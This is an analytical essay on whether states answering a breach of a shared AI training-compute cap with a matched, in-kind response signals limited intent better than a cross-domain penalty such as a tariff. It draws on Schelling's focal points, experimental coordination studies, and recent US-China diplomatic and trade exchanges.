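# Like-for-like responses to AI breaches as signals of limited intent

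## AI limits between rivals and the choice of how to answer a breach

An AI limit between rivals is an agreement by two states to each restrict part of their AI development as long as the other does too. The United States and the Soviet Union built their nuclear arms treaties on the same condition. No higher authority can enforce such an agreement between great powers. An international court can rule against one of them, but no police force will carry out the ruling. So each side relies on its own ability to respond if the other cheats. It can resume the development it had restricted, retaliate in another area, or leave the agreement.

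When a state responds to a breach of an AI limit, its rival will search the response for clues about what comes next. Old advice associated with the American economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling is to answer in kind, because a reply that resembles the offence shows its purpose and limits. Schelling was interested in tacit bargaining, in which two sides reach or keep an understanding through actions rather than explicit negotiation. The argument comes from war and diplomacy, and strategists later applied it to conflict in space. Extending it to AI requires care, because a state that trains a large model in reprisal also gains the model, whereas one that bombs an airfield gains little beyond the reprisal itself.

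### What the two sides could limit

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper about how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, sketches a set of AI limits between rival states. States would prohibit any training run above a cap on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Most of the other rules protect this cap. States would move every large cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres, install mechanisms that check what the chips are doing, and track chip production so that new chips go only to monitored sites. They would also restrict some research and let rivals verify all of these measures.

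Training is the natural thing to cap because it takes so much hardware. Barnett notes that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train, but the finished model can run on a single cluster of only a few. It is also much easier to stop a model from being made than to get rid of it afterwards. The weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can be copied like any other file, and training itself leaves copies on many machines. Nobody knows how to prove to a suspicious rival that every copy is gone, so a state caught breaking the cap can't simply give up what it gained.

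The research restrictions help keep a compute cap effective as methods improve. Better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, and the estimates that Barnett cites range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 per year. Even at the lowest estimate, a developer who stays exactly at the cap next year could produce a model as capable as one that takes three times the permitted compute today. Without some restraint on research, the cap would have to keep falling to hold ability at the same level.

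A state could also grant or withhold access for inspectors. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow accepted invasive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep mutual distrust, but expects trouble over access to military data centres and classified research programmes. It is also hard to know how much any of this monitoring could prove.

Barnett discusses enforcement only briefly, writing that "States must believe that violations will be detected and met with consequences," which in extreme cases might include military action against the violator's AI programme. Leaders might be unwilling to go that far, but Barnett argues that those worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably be worried enough to follow through. That may be right, but it doesn't settle what a government should do about one oversized training run, which falls far short of a reason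 for war. Elsewhere the paper mentions diplomatic or economic pressure and the threat of force as ways to deal with states that refuse to have their chips tracked. It doesn't consider answering a forbidden run with another forbidden run. This omission is understandable, because if the two sides signed the agreement on the grounds that large training runs endanger everybody, a second run would add to the danger.

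### Two replies to one forbidden run

A matched response, or in-kind response, resembles the breach in act, clause, target or amount. If B shuts inspectors out of a data centre, A shuts B's inspectors out of a comparable one. If B resumes a forbidden line of research, A resumes it too. A cross-domain penalty falls in a different field from the breach, such as a tariff, a financial sanction or the expulsion of diplomats.

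A hypothetical case makes the choice concrete. States A and B have agreed to cap every training run at 10^26 FLOP. A now estimates that B has carried out a run of 3×10^26 FLOP, three times the permitted amount. A wants to punish this and also wants to keep the agreement. It has two replies in mind:

- A carries out one training run of 3×10^26 FLOP of its own and then goes back to the cap.
- A keeps to the cap and puts a tariff on goods from B.

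We can roughly estimate how long the first reply would take. Suppose each of A's chips does 4×10^14 useful operations per second, about what a good data-centre chip of the early 2020s achieves in practice. With 100,000 of them, a run at the cap takes 29 days and a run at three times the cap takes 87. Newer chips or more of them would shorten this. Still, the matched response may go on for weeks, unlike a single air strike, and for most of that time B can't see A stop, which is what matters most to B.

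The argument for matching is that it shows a rival both what is being punished and where the punishment will end. If B breaks a compute cap and A responds by exceeding the same cap by the same margin, the response is supposed to identify the offence by its form, with the size of B's breach marking the stopping point. Other responses can convey one message without the other. If A announces a tariff together with a full account of B's training run, B knows the reason but may have no idea when the tariff will come off. A tariff with a fixed expiry date and no explanation may leave B unsure what it is being punished for.

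The legibility of a response is how reliably the rival can infer which act it punishes, where it will stop and what would end it. When A responds to a breach by B, A hopes B will infer limited intent, meaning that A aims to punish that one breach and then return to the agreement. A's fear is that B will infer breakout, meaning that A is leaving a limit to gain a lead before B can react. The two may be hard to tell apart because a matched response and the first month of a breakout may involve the same chips doing the same work.

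If B misses the first message, the punishment is wasted, because B takes the tariff for ordinary trade politics, sees no connection with its training run, and starts another. Missing the second message is worse. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) describe a race between states to build artificial superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks) as a trust dilemma. Each state prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome, and will race only if it believes that the other will. An agreement between them therefore depends on what each expects the other to do, and A's reply gives B evidence about what to expect from A.

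A small loss of trust may be enough to end an agreement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that B values mutual restraint at 4, racing while A holds back at 3, a race by both at 2, and holding back while A races at 0. Let p be the probability, in B's judgement, that A will keep to the cap from now on. Restraint is then worth 4p to B, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so B does better with restraint only if p is above 2/3. If p starts at 0.8 and A's reply, which A meant as a one-off, lowers it to 0.6, B will race. The agreement then ends even though both states would still have preferred to keep it.

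This model doesn't easily explain why B carried out the run if it liked mutual restraint best. B may have suspected A of cheating first, or a company or a ministry may have acted without permission. Katzke and Futerman may also have the preferences wrong. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed about this and put survival first. They then argue that racing invites war and loss of control, so trying to win isn't worth it. A government that thinks those dangers are exaggerated would prefer to race while its rival holds back. That is a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by cheating whatever the other does, and reassurance alone doesn't prevent cheating. B has to expect to lose more than it gains by cheating. A doesn't know which kind of rival it faces, so its reply has to hurt enough to deter an opportunist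 without convincing a nervous rival that the agreement is over.

The example is also simpler than real cases in two ways. First, B exceeded the cap by a factor of three, while a real violator might commit a partial breach, such as a run 5 per cent over the cap or a refusal to admit inspectors by a state that still respects the cap. An equal reply to a partial breach is harder to define. Second, the example gives only A's estimate of what happened. In an ambiguous breach, it is uncertain whether the forbidden act took place, who ordered it, or whether the rule forbids it at all, so A may be punishing a state that did nothing wrong.

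### Where the United States and China stand

Any serious limit would have to include the United States and China. As of early December 2026, neither government has announced a binding reciprocal limit on AI development. They do have a dialogue, an emergency channel and a loosely worded understanding about military use.

The first two date from Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September. Under the White House fact sheet, quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the two countries established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The fact sheet also announced a bilateral channel for incidents. China's state news agency confirmed both points in a short bulletin, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's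 preferred term for AI in general. The White House said both sides had agreed to adopt it, but the English version of the Chinese bulletin used "artificial intelligence". ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

A state could use an incident channel to explain its reply to a breach as well as to warn of an accident. Nobody knows whether the U.S.-China channel could carry such an explanation. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November,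 but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

American officials have been fairly open that they don't want the talks to lead to limits. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, wrote in a post quoted by Stan that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Trump agreed to the alert system in September but was reluctant to add guardrails, for fear of losing the American lead. According to the same article, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), which also covered the speech, noted that the arrangement involves no commitment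 to slow AI development.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. Neither account mentions a session of the dialogue promised for November. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that by the end of the month neither side had explained how the military understanding would work.

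A cross-domain penalty for an AI breach, such as a tariff, would come on top of trade and technology measures already under way or pending between the US and China. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. AsiaOne reports that tariff cuts on some $30 billion of imports, and the fate of a tariff truce, appear to await a further Trump–Xi meeting in Miami in mid-December.

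The Shenzhen understanding is the closest the two countries have to a shared rule about AI, but it is poorly suited to like-for-like responses. Bessent's wording shifts within one interview, from human involvement in "any military decisions" to a bar on launching a "major military operation" without a human. A small automated strike might break the first version but not the second. If one side let a machine launch an attack unsupervised, a like-for-like response would be another unsupervised attack, which few people would consider measured.

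## How a matched response shows what is punished and where it stops

Schelling's case for answering in kind grew out of the question of how people cooperate without talking. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) asked a group of people in New Haven, Connecticut, to imagine having to meet somebody in New York City, with no agreed place or time and no way to get in touch. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everybody chose noon. When he offered a prize to pairs who both named the same side of a coin, 36 people said heads and 6 said tails. People pick heads, even though it is no better than tails, because they expect their partner to expect it. Schelling called an option that stands out to both sides a focal point.

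Rivals can also use focal points to bargain tacitly, provided that each prefers a poor bargain to none. In another of the puzzles, two commanders each want to occupy as much of a map as possible without a fight. Each sends troops to a line without knowing the other's choice, and any overlap or large gap leads to a clash. A river crosses the map. It may divide the land unfairly, but it is the easiest line to guess. Of the people who played one commander, 14 out of 22 drew their line along the river, as did 14 out of 23 who played the other. The rest drew 14 different lines, hardly any of which would have matched an opponent's.

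A focal point also gives a party that is conceding ground or advancing a place to stop. Schelling imagines a negotiator who has demanded 60 per cent and has to give ground. The negotiator can hold firm at 50 per cent, but at 49 the other side will assume that the negotiator will keep conceding, and will wait. Likewise, an army can retreat or advance to a river without its enemy concluding that it will keep going. A matched response needs a similar stopping place, because B has to believe that A has finished.

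Schelling concluded that limits nobody negotiates have to differ from the alternatives in kind, not just in degree. The European powers didn't use poison gas against each other on the battlefields of the Second World War. Allowing some gas would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom, which a limit of "no gas" avoided. He thought the same about nuclear weapons in Korea, where a limit of ten would have been no easier to justify than a limit of eleven.

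Anyone who wants to cap training compute ought to worry that a limit of 10^26 FLOP is purely a matter of degree. Nothing special happens to a model at 1.1×10^26, so two states could never have settled on the limit tacitly. They can hold to it only because they wrote it down, which made an arbitrary number known to both.

Once B has crossed the line, the two sides need a new place to stop, and there are only a few candidates. One is the size of B's own run. The figure of 3×10^26 is arbitrary in itself, but it follows from the simple rule of doing as much as the other side did and no more. Another is the old cap, which has the pull that Schelling ascribes to the status quo ante. The matched response in the training-cap example uses both, since A goes up to B's figure once and then returns to the cap. If A instead trained a model at 5×10^26, B would have no reason to expect A to stop there.

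Schelling also warned against retaliating somewhere else. A local attack defines a place, and both sides may tacitly confine the fighting to it. If the victim chooses a different method and place for its reply, the attacker finds it much harder to work out what limits the victim has in mind, and so has little chance to accept them. Schelling was writing about the geography of war, so applying this to trade policy extends his argument, but the reasoning carries over fairly well.

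### Keeping things in the same currency

Six years later, Schelling discussed the form of a punishment in a chapter of *Arms and Influence* called "The Idiom of Military Action". Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reprints long extracts. Schelling had heard that when a farm dog kills a chicken, the owner ties the dead bird around the dog's neck. If discomfort were all that mattered, the owner could also tie a dead chicken around the neck of a dog that soiled the rug. The chicken is meant to connect the penalty with the offence.

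Whether this works on dogs I leave to farmers.

A reprisal has to convey which act is being punished and when the punishment will end. The dog may learn which act brought on the chicken, but it can't tell when the owner will take it off, so the image covers only the first.

Schelling's other example shows this better. If Moscow restricted the travel of American diplomats, Washington would first think of restricting the travel of Soviet diplomats, not of retaliating over fisheries or commerce. He called this an idiom, a tendency to keep an exchange in the same currency. Washington had let Soviet diplomats travel partly because Moscow did the same for Americans, so both sides can see that lifting one restriction should lift the other. In the passage that Isegoria reprints, a reprisal is essentially an action that a state had been withholding, and could have continued to withhold if the other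 side had kept the bargain.

That definition supports matching better than the chicken example does. A state that holds back only because its rival holds back has tied its conduct to the rival's before anyone tries to send a signal. When A drops such a restraint, B knows that returning to its own restraint would bring it back. A tariff has no such tie to the training cap, since A never offered B low tariffs in return for small training runs.

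### Retaliation as a symbol

Schelling does not fully explain how a resemblance can convey so much information. Ron Gurantz, who studies national security at the US Army War College, has tried to. In *Symbolic Communication and Cross-Domain Deterrence* (2024), he argues that in-kind retaliation is essentially a symbolic act, which communicates its purpose by resembling the original attack. In *Terrestrial Responses to Space Aggression*, a 2023 article about attacks on satellites, he writes that the punished state has to understand that the action answers a specific provocation, is limited, and will stop if the provocations stop. A rival that takes the action for opportunism may feel compelled to hit back.

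A matched response works as a symbol only if B sees the connection between its offence and A's reply, knows that A sees it, and knows that A expects B to see it. A clever connection that only A's analysts notice is no use. Obvious connections therefore work better than ingenious ones, for the same reason that people who have to meet in New York without having agreed on a place tend to choose Grand Central.

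Gurantz doubts that an official explanation can make up for a response that doesn't resemble the breach. In early 2007 China destroyed one of its own old satellites with a missile. In February 2008 the United States shot down one of its own, and said that it was removing a safety hazard. Russia, China and many outside experts took the shot as an answer to the Chinese test. Gurantz infers that observers would also disbelieve a government that claimed to be retaliating when its action looked unrelated. The case gives this inference only modest support, because Washington was denying something that looked true and that it had reasons to deny. A government that admits to a reprisal and publishes its evidence might be believed more readily. A could still face Washington's problem if it accuses B of breaking the cap and then starts a large training run that it had planned for months. B will probably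 see a reprisal whatever A says.

Gurantz writes that a reply can resemble the offence in the act itself, the target, the timing, the weapon, the location, and the duration and intensity. In 2022 North Korea fired eight missiles into the sea, and South Korea and the United States responded by firing eight into the same waters. In 1993, after Iraq's foiled plot to kill former president George H. W. Bush, American missiles hit the headquarters of the Iraqi intelligence service. Colin Powell, then the top US military officer, called the building the "closest thing to the provocation". When the offence breaches an agreement, the reply can also match the clause that was broken.

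| What matches | Past example | What A could do after B's forbidden run |
|---|---|---|
| Act | South Korea flew drones across the border after North Korea did | Carry out a forbidden run of its own |
| Amount | Eight missiles for eight missiles | Use 3×10^26 FLOP and no more |
| Target | A strike on the agency behind the 1993 plot | Cut off the laboratory that trained B's model from A's chips and cloud services |
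| Place | Missiles into the same waters | Use a military data centre if B used one |
| Weapon | US flights by nuclear-capable bombers after North Korean nuclear tests | Withdraw chips from inspection if B trained on hidden chips |
| Timing | Prompt US air strikes after an Iraqi attack on Kurdish forces in 1996 | Act within days of presenting the evidence |
| Clause | Travel limits for travel limits | Suspend the training cap for itself and keep every other obligation |

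These are not equally good. Timing is weak by itself. In 1996 the United States bombed air defences in southern Iraq because allies wouldn't let it use their bases to reach the Kurdish north. The American commander stressed speed over the damage done, and France objected that the targets had nothing to do with the offence. Place matters less for computing than for war, because a model trained in one building is much like a model trained in another. Punishing the guilty laboratory at least identifies the culprit, but B could easily mistake it for another move in a dispute over chips.

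Suspending the clause looks the most promising. A can release itself from the cap without training anything, so it can match the form of B's breach without making a second dangerous model. Lawyers would also recognise the move, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to suspend a two-party treaty in whole or in part after the other side commits a material breach. But unless A attached a number and a date to the suspension, B would know which obligation A had dropped but not how far A meant to go.

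### Two replies that the other side understood

On 21 July 2020 the United States gave China 72 hours to close its consulate in Houston, which American officials described as a hub for spying and the theft of intellectual property. On 24 July China matched the order in kind and amount, giving the United States 72 hours to close its consulate in Chengdu.

China could have chosen a different American consulate to close. Closing the one in Wuhan would have done the United States little harm, since most American staff had left early in the pandemic, while closing the one in Hong Kong would have done much more. Chengdu, whose district included Tibet, fell somewhere between. China's foreign ministry called the Chengdu closure a legitimate and necessary response to the American order to close China's consulate in Houston, and urged Washington to withdraw that order so that relations could recover.

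Washington understood what Beijing was punishing. A White House spokesman urged China to stop its malign activities instead of retaliating tit for tat. He rejected China's justification for closing the Chengdu consulate but accepted that the closure was a response to the Houston order. Beijing was less willing to read the Houston order as a punishment for spying, and called it a political provocation and an unprecedented escalation. China would hardly have admitted to espionage, so its public statements don't establish what its leaders believed. Even so, the two governments disagreed less about the meaning of China's matching closure than about the US order, which answered spying with a closure.

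Neither government closed another consulate that summer, so the exchange stopped where the matching suggested it would. But the two closed consulates stayed shut for years. If the training cap followed the same pattern, A and B would each carry out one forbidden run, not escalate further, and never restore the cap.

When Iran retaliated against the United States in June 2025, it matched the number of weapons used. On 22 June American bombers dropped 14 very large bombs on Iranian nuclear sites. The next day Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid in Qatar, the largest American base in the Middle East. Iran's Supreme National Security Council announced that it had used as many missiles as the United States had used bombs, and that the base was far from Qatari homes. Iran had also given warning, for which President Trump thanked it. He said the Iranians had got it out of their "system", and within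 hours he announced a ceasefire between Israel and Iran. He evidently inferred that Iran had finished, and the United States did not strike back.

The match was only approximate. The figure of 14 bombs leaves out more than two dozen cruise missiles that an American submarine fired in the same operation. Trump counted 14 Iranian missiles, while Qatar counted 19. Nobody seems to have minded, which suggests that a claim of equality can be enough when both sides want to stop. It is also hard to separate the effect of the number from the effect of everything else Iran did. The warning and the absence of casualties probably did more to reassure Washington than the number of missiles.

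Eight months later, on 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. The reply at Al Udeid had ended one round of fighting, but it hadn't settled the future of Iran's nuclear programme or deterred another attack. Earlier, in October 2024, Israel had answered an Iranian missile attack by striking military sites. Just Security cited reports that those sites had been involved in the attack, and took the choice of targets as a sign that the round might soon end. That round also ended, but Israel attacked Iran again the following June.

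An article in War on the Rocks compares chicken, in which both players know they could be ruined, with bumper cars, in which neither expects much damage and one may be tempted to test the limits. The article's example is Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, which began with slow drones that took hours to arrive, but Iran's reply at Al Udeid seems to fit as well. Trump called that reply "very weak" in the same post in which he thanked Iran for the warning. This shows that a rival can understand a reply perfectly and still not be deterred, though it can't prove that a gentle reply invited the later war, which had other causes. A faces the same difficulty with B, because the features that make a reply reassuring, such as advance notice and a small fixed size, also make it easy to endure.

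### Focal points when interests conflict

Two successful cases don't establish much, especially when the parties may have wanted to stop anyway. Laboratory experiments are a stricter test of the theory. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) examines what happens to a focal point when the two sides want slightly different things.

The game is very simple. The instructions, reproduced by Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, in *Web Appendix to "The Power of Focal Points is Limited"*, told students that they would play for real money against an anonymous classmate. Each chose X or Y, and a pair earned money only if both chose the same letter. In the equal version each player got $5 for matching on either letter. In the unequal versions, matching on X gave one player $5 and the other a larger sum, and matching on Y reversed the two amounts. Isoni, Sugden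 and Zheng (2020), in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, report the results:

| The two payments | Players choosing X | Chance that a random pair matches |
|---|---|---|
| $5 and $5 | 76% | 64% |
| $5 and $5.10 | 52% | 38% |
| $5 and $6 | 48% | 46% |
| $5 and $10 | 48% | 47% |

Two people tossing coins would match half the time, so a difference of ten cents removed the advantage of having a focal point and left the players matching less often than chance. With ten cents at stake, mismatches arose because the players whom X favoured chose it less often than their partners did. With $1 or $5 at stake, they arose because most players on each side chose the letter that paid them more.

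This is much worse than Schelling found. In his similar game, matching on heads paid one player $3 and the other $2, and matching on tails reversed the amounts. Heads was chosen by 16 of the 22 players who stood to get $3 from it and 15 of the 22 who stood to get $2, so a random pair would have matched about 58 per cent of the time. But he described his sample as unscientific, and the later experiment deserves more weight. Higher stakes don't seem to help either. In a follow-up described by Isoni and colleagues, Parravano and Poulsen tripled the payments and found that players in the unequal games used the focal point no more than before.

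Focal points work better when they link each player to a particular share. In a design Isoni and colleagues developed in 2013, two players sit at opposite ends of a grid and claim discs worth money. If both claim the same disc, neither earns anything. When one disc was worth 6 and the other 5, more than three-quarters of players claimed the disc nearer to their own base. Pairs captured about 65 per cent of the available money, compared with 49 per cent when neither disc was clearly nearer to one player. The benefit shrank as the gap between the discs' values grew. With discs worth 10 and 1, closeness raised the share captured only from 35 to 37 per cent.

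Making the cue more conspicuous can also help in some games. Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng (2022), in *Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points*, found that it restored some coordination when the degree of conflict was constant, but not when the outcomes also differed in how unequal and how efficient they were.

An AI reprisal looks more like those harder games. Suppose A and B each use 3×10^26 FLOP. If A has better training methods, it gets a better model from the same compute, and B will think A should have stopped sooner, especially if B's own run partly failed. Neither side knows exactly what the other gained, and such uncertainty doesn't seem to make people more accommodating. In another experiment that Isoni and colleagues describe, players with hidden payoffs were less likely to follow the obvious cue than players in an equivalent game without conflict.

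But these games test only part of the argument. The players move once, at the same time, and have to settle on a common outcome, whereas B sees A's response before deciding what to do. B can recognise that A is responding to the forbidden run even if B thinks the response is excessive. The experiments therefore cast more doubt on the claim that matching shows where a punishment stops than on the claim that it shows what A is punishing.

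In a 1993 experiment by Cooper and others, also covered in the survey, one player's preferred outcome came about in 19 per cent of cases when neither player could communicate. When that player could send a non-binding message, the figure rose to 96 per cent. If A said where it would stop, that might show its limits more clearly than a perfectly equal training run. The experiment somewhat overstates how much such a statement would help, because its players had no reason to lie about what they would choose. A state planning a breakout would have a strong reason to call its first run a limited reprisal.

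### Whether rivals share the same landmarks

What stands out to people depends on their culture and on how they know each other. Schelling's respondents lived a train ride from Grand Central, and people from Chengdu might well have picked somewhere else. The American Economic Association reports that Schelling compared finding a focal point by analysis with using a computer to tell whether a joke is funny.

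Some experimental evidence supports the worry. Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, discuss earlier work by Bardsley and colleagues in which players in England and the Netherlands tried to choose the same city as a partner. Dutch players choosing from Mannheim, Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid most often chose Mannheim, the odd one out. English players choosing from Calais, Berlin, Paris, Prague and Rome mostly chose Paris. Each group coordinated fairly well, but apparently by a different rule. A Dutch player paired with an English one might therefore fail to match, even if both were sure the answer was obvious. But nobody tested such pairs, and the two lists differed, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

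Gneezy and Rottenstreich's experiments on American students show that a focal point can fail even within one culture. When students tried to choose the same item as each other from James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce and Tianjin, 64 per cent chose Tianjin, the only city. Only 22 per cent did when Abraham Lincoln and George Washington replaced the obscure presidents. Asked to find the odd item, 80 per cent still picked Tianjin, but most didn't use that difference to coordinate when more famous options were available. A government deciding how to read a rival's training run will also have more prominent things to consider, such as a tariff dispute or an approaching summit, and may miss a connection that the rival thought was obvious.

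Even adversaries with a long history can interpret the same response differently. Israel and Hezbollah had fought for decades and had unwritten rules, but they applied different ones when Israel killed the Hezbollah commander Fuad Shukr in Beirut in July 2024, after an attack that it blamed on Hezbollah. According to an article from the US Army War College, Israel saw the killing as a way to enforce norms that protect civilians. For Hezbollah, a strike that hurt civilians in Beirut challenged an informal understanding about when attacks on Lebanese civilians would bring attacks on Israeli towns.

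The best reply to all this is that rivals need to share only a short list of obvious moves in one narrow line of business, not a whole culture, and governments can build up that list through practice and written rules. American and Chinese officials easily saw the link between Houston and Chengdu because diplomats have long experience of closing consulates and expelling each other's staff. In the extracts that Isegoria reprints, Schelling makes a similar point about the Second World War, when enemies who agreed on almost nothing else kept to many of the rules on prisoners and hospitals. He doubted that conscience explained it. The rules were already written down, and each side could follow them on condition that the other did.

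An AI agreement would supply the same kind of text, with numbered clauses and a cap that both sides had signed. That largely answers the objection when the breach and the reply fall under the same clause, but it helps less with conduct that the text doesn't cover. States also have no history of AI reprisals to learn from, and Washington and Beijing don't yet share even an English name for the technology. Gurantz thinks that states can create new associations deliberately, but expects it to be difficult.

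A smaller worry is that officials might not behave like the students in these experiments. Dai, Zheng and Zizzo (2023) compared Chinese tax administrators with Chinese university students and found that the two groups played coordination games almost the same way, although students were more attracted to a focal point that paid both players equally. Since everyone in the study was Chinese, it doesn't show how either group would coordinate with an American partner.

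### Breaking the idiom on purpose

Schelling wrote that there are times for a state to be rude and do the unexpected instead of answering in kind. A government may want to shock its adversary or show that its patience has run out, and it may find the traditional replies too restrictive. The idiom of answering in kind still matters then, because a departure from it is dramatic only if both sides know what the normal reply would have been.

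Schelling's example comes from the border between Israel and Syria, where Syrian artillery had often harassed Israeli military outposts and Israel had replied with fire from the ground. In late 1964 Syrian guns fired on civilians, and Israel sent aircraft to silence them. Schelling had heard that Israel wanted to answer a serious departure from routine with one of its own, and that it accepted the risk of a wider war. This could be called another sort of match, since both sides broke with custom, but it gave Syria less idea of where Israel would stop than another exchange of shells would have.

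A reply that doesn't match is harder for B to interpret because A may have broken the idiom on purpose. Suppose A answers B's training run with a tariff. B couldn't tell from the tariff alone why A chose it. A may have wanted to punish the run without building a dangerous model, and a tariff may have been the best penalty available. Or A may have deliberately avoided a matching reply to show that it no longer feels bound by their understanding. Schelling mentions a further motive, using the rival's offence as an excuse for something unrelated that the state already wanted to do.

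## Why penalties in other domains are easier to misread

Suppose a state loses a satellite to an attack and responds by bombing one of the attacker's railway bridges. The two losses may be about equally damaging, but Gurantz, who gives this example, expects the attacker to see the bombing as opportunism, perhaps the start of a wider campaign or a chance to hit a target the responding state's generals had wanted to hit anyway.

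A tariff on B's exports is much less frightening than a bomb, but as in the bridge example, nothing about it points to B's training run. B can connect the two only through what A says, when A acts, or what A has done in the past. Lewis notes in *Cross-Domain Deterrence and Credible Threats* that deterrence assumes the other side interprets threats correctly. That is a lot to assume when the penalty is in an unrelated field.

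### Too many possible motives

Governments impose tariffs to protect an industry, to raise money, to gain leverage in a negotiation, and now and then to punish. B has to work out which of these explains A's tariff, and the answer depends heavily on how often A does this sort of thing anyway. Suppose B thinks it equally likely that A has decided to punish the run and that A has let the matter drop. Suppose also that A introduces some new trade measure against B in one month out of three, whatever B does. A tariff in the month after the run should then raise B's confidence that A is punishing it from 50 to 75 per cent. If A instead responds with a forbidden run, which it would otherwise carry out in perhaps one month out of fifty, B's confidence should rise to 98 per cent. (Both figures assume that A always acts once it has decided to punish.)

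A could announce its reason, but B may suspect the motive that Schelling mentioned, of using an offence as an excuse.

New trade measures between the United States and China are frequent enough to make misreading a real problem, even when the measures concern AI. Just Security's *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy* describes an example from May 2025, when negotiators from the two countries agreed in Geneva to calm a tariff fight. At about the same time, the US Commerce Department warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world would violate American export controls. Beijing was furious and said the warning undermined the truce, although the American negotiators may not have known it was coming.

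Shortly before the next talks, in June, Washington restricted exports of chip-design software and ethane. It agreed to lift the restrictions when the talks were over. Ethane is a gas used to make petrochemicals. It has little to do with weapons and China can buy it elsewhere, so restricting it was plainly a bid for leverage. Later that summer Washington said it would let Nvidia sell its H20 AI chip to China. Some observers guessed this was a concession in return for Chinese minerals, but Chinese officials said Washington had made the decision on its own. Nvidia and AMD then agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China. Lawyers, economists and security experts reacted with disbelief, according to Chatham House's *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025).

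By September, a Chinese official could have attributed the next American chip control to security, bargaining, revenue or disorganisation. In *Walling Off China* (2025), officials told The Wire China that export controls had taken second place to trade talks. Licence approvals had stopped, with tens of thousands of applications waiting. A Chinese company whose chips didn't arrive that month would have struggled to tell whether the cause was a sanction or the backlog.

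### The exchange of autumn 2025

On 29 September 2025 the Commerce Department introduced its affiliates rule, which extended an export blacklist to companies at least half-owned by companies already on it. On 9 October China announced new controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, chips and weapons. The controls applied even to some trade between foreign companies. China also added 14 companies to its own blacklist. The next day Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff on all Chinese goods from 1 November.

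The two governments described these moves very differently:

| Move | How the government that made it described it | How the other government described it |
|---|---|---|
| US affiliates rule | Closing a loophole that let blacklisted companies buy through subsidiaries | An abuse of export controls that spoiled the atmosphere for trade talks |
| Chinese rare-earth controls | Protecting national security by keeping the metals from foreign military users | A hostile surprise from a country that had been "lying in wait" |
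| US tariff threat | A reply to the rare-earth controls | A double standard, and the wrong way to deal with China |

China's commerce ministry did not at first present the rare-earth controls as a reply to anything, but on 12 October, after the tariff threat, it listed the affiliates rule among the American measures that had damaged relations since September. Even Just Security says only that the controls were probably in part a response to the rule. Trump wondered in his post whether China had timed the controls to coincide with the Middle East peace agreement. He didn't mention the affiliates rule, which his administration had issued eleven days earlier. His trade representative, Jamieson Greer, complained that China had given Washington no notice and had put off a phone call that American officials requested.

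This apparent misreading may have been a pretense. Gurantz points out that a state may pretend not to understand a message it doesn't want to accept, and Trump had an obvious interest in treating the controls as unprovoked.

The episode also suggests that matching a measure in kind doesn't always signal limited intent. China's controls closely resembled the American rule. Both were export controls that reached foreign companies, and China's even had its own 50 per cent ownership test. Washington still described the result as an attack, probably because China's controls threatened far more of the world's industry. The tariff threat was more clearly a reply in another field, yet its purpose was the easiest to see because Trump announced the reason along with the penalty.

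On 30 October Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and reached what TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025) calls a freeze-for-freeze agreement. Washington suspended the affiliates rule and Beijing paused its rare-earth controls. By then each government evidently knew which measure the other wanted removed, but reaching the agreement took three weeks, a threat to tax all Chinese goods at 100 per cent, and a meeting between the two presidents. Although a trade relationship can withstand that, an AI agreement might not survive three weeks in which each side suspects the other of preparing to race.

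American chip controls are still hard to interpret. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, describes them as caught between deal-making with China and strict enforcement, and predicts a policy between the two.

### How large a tariff equals a training run?

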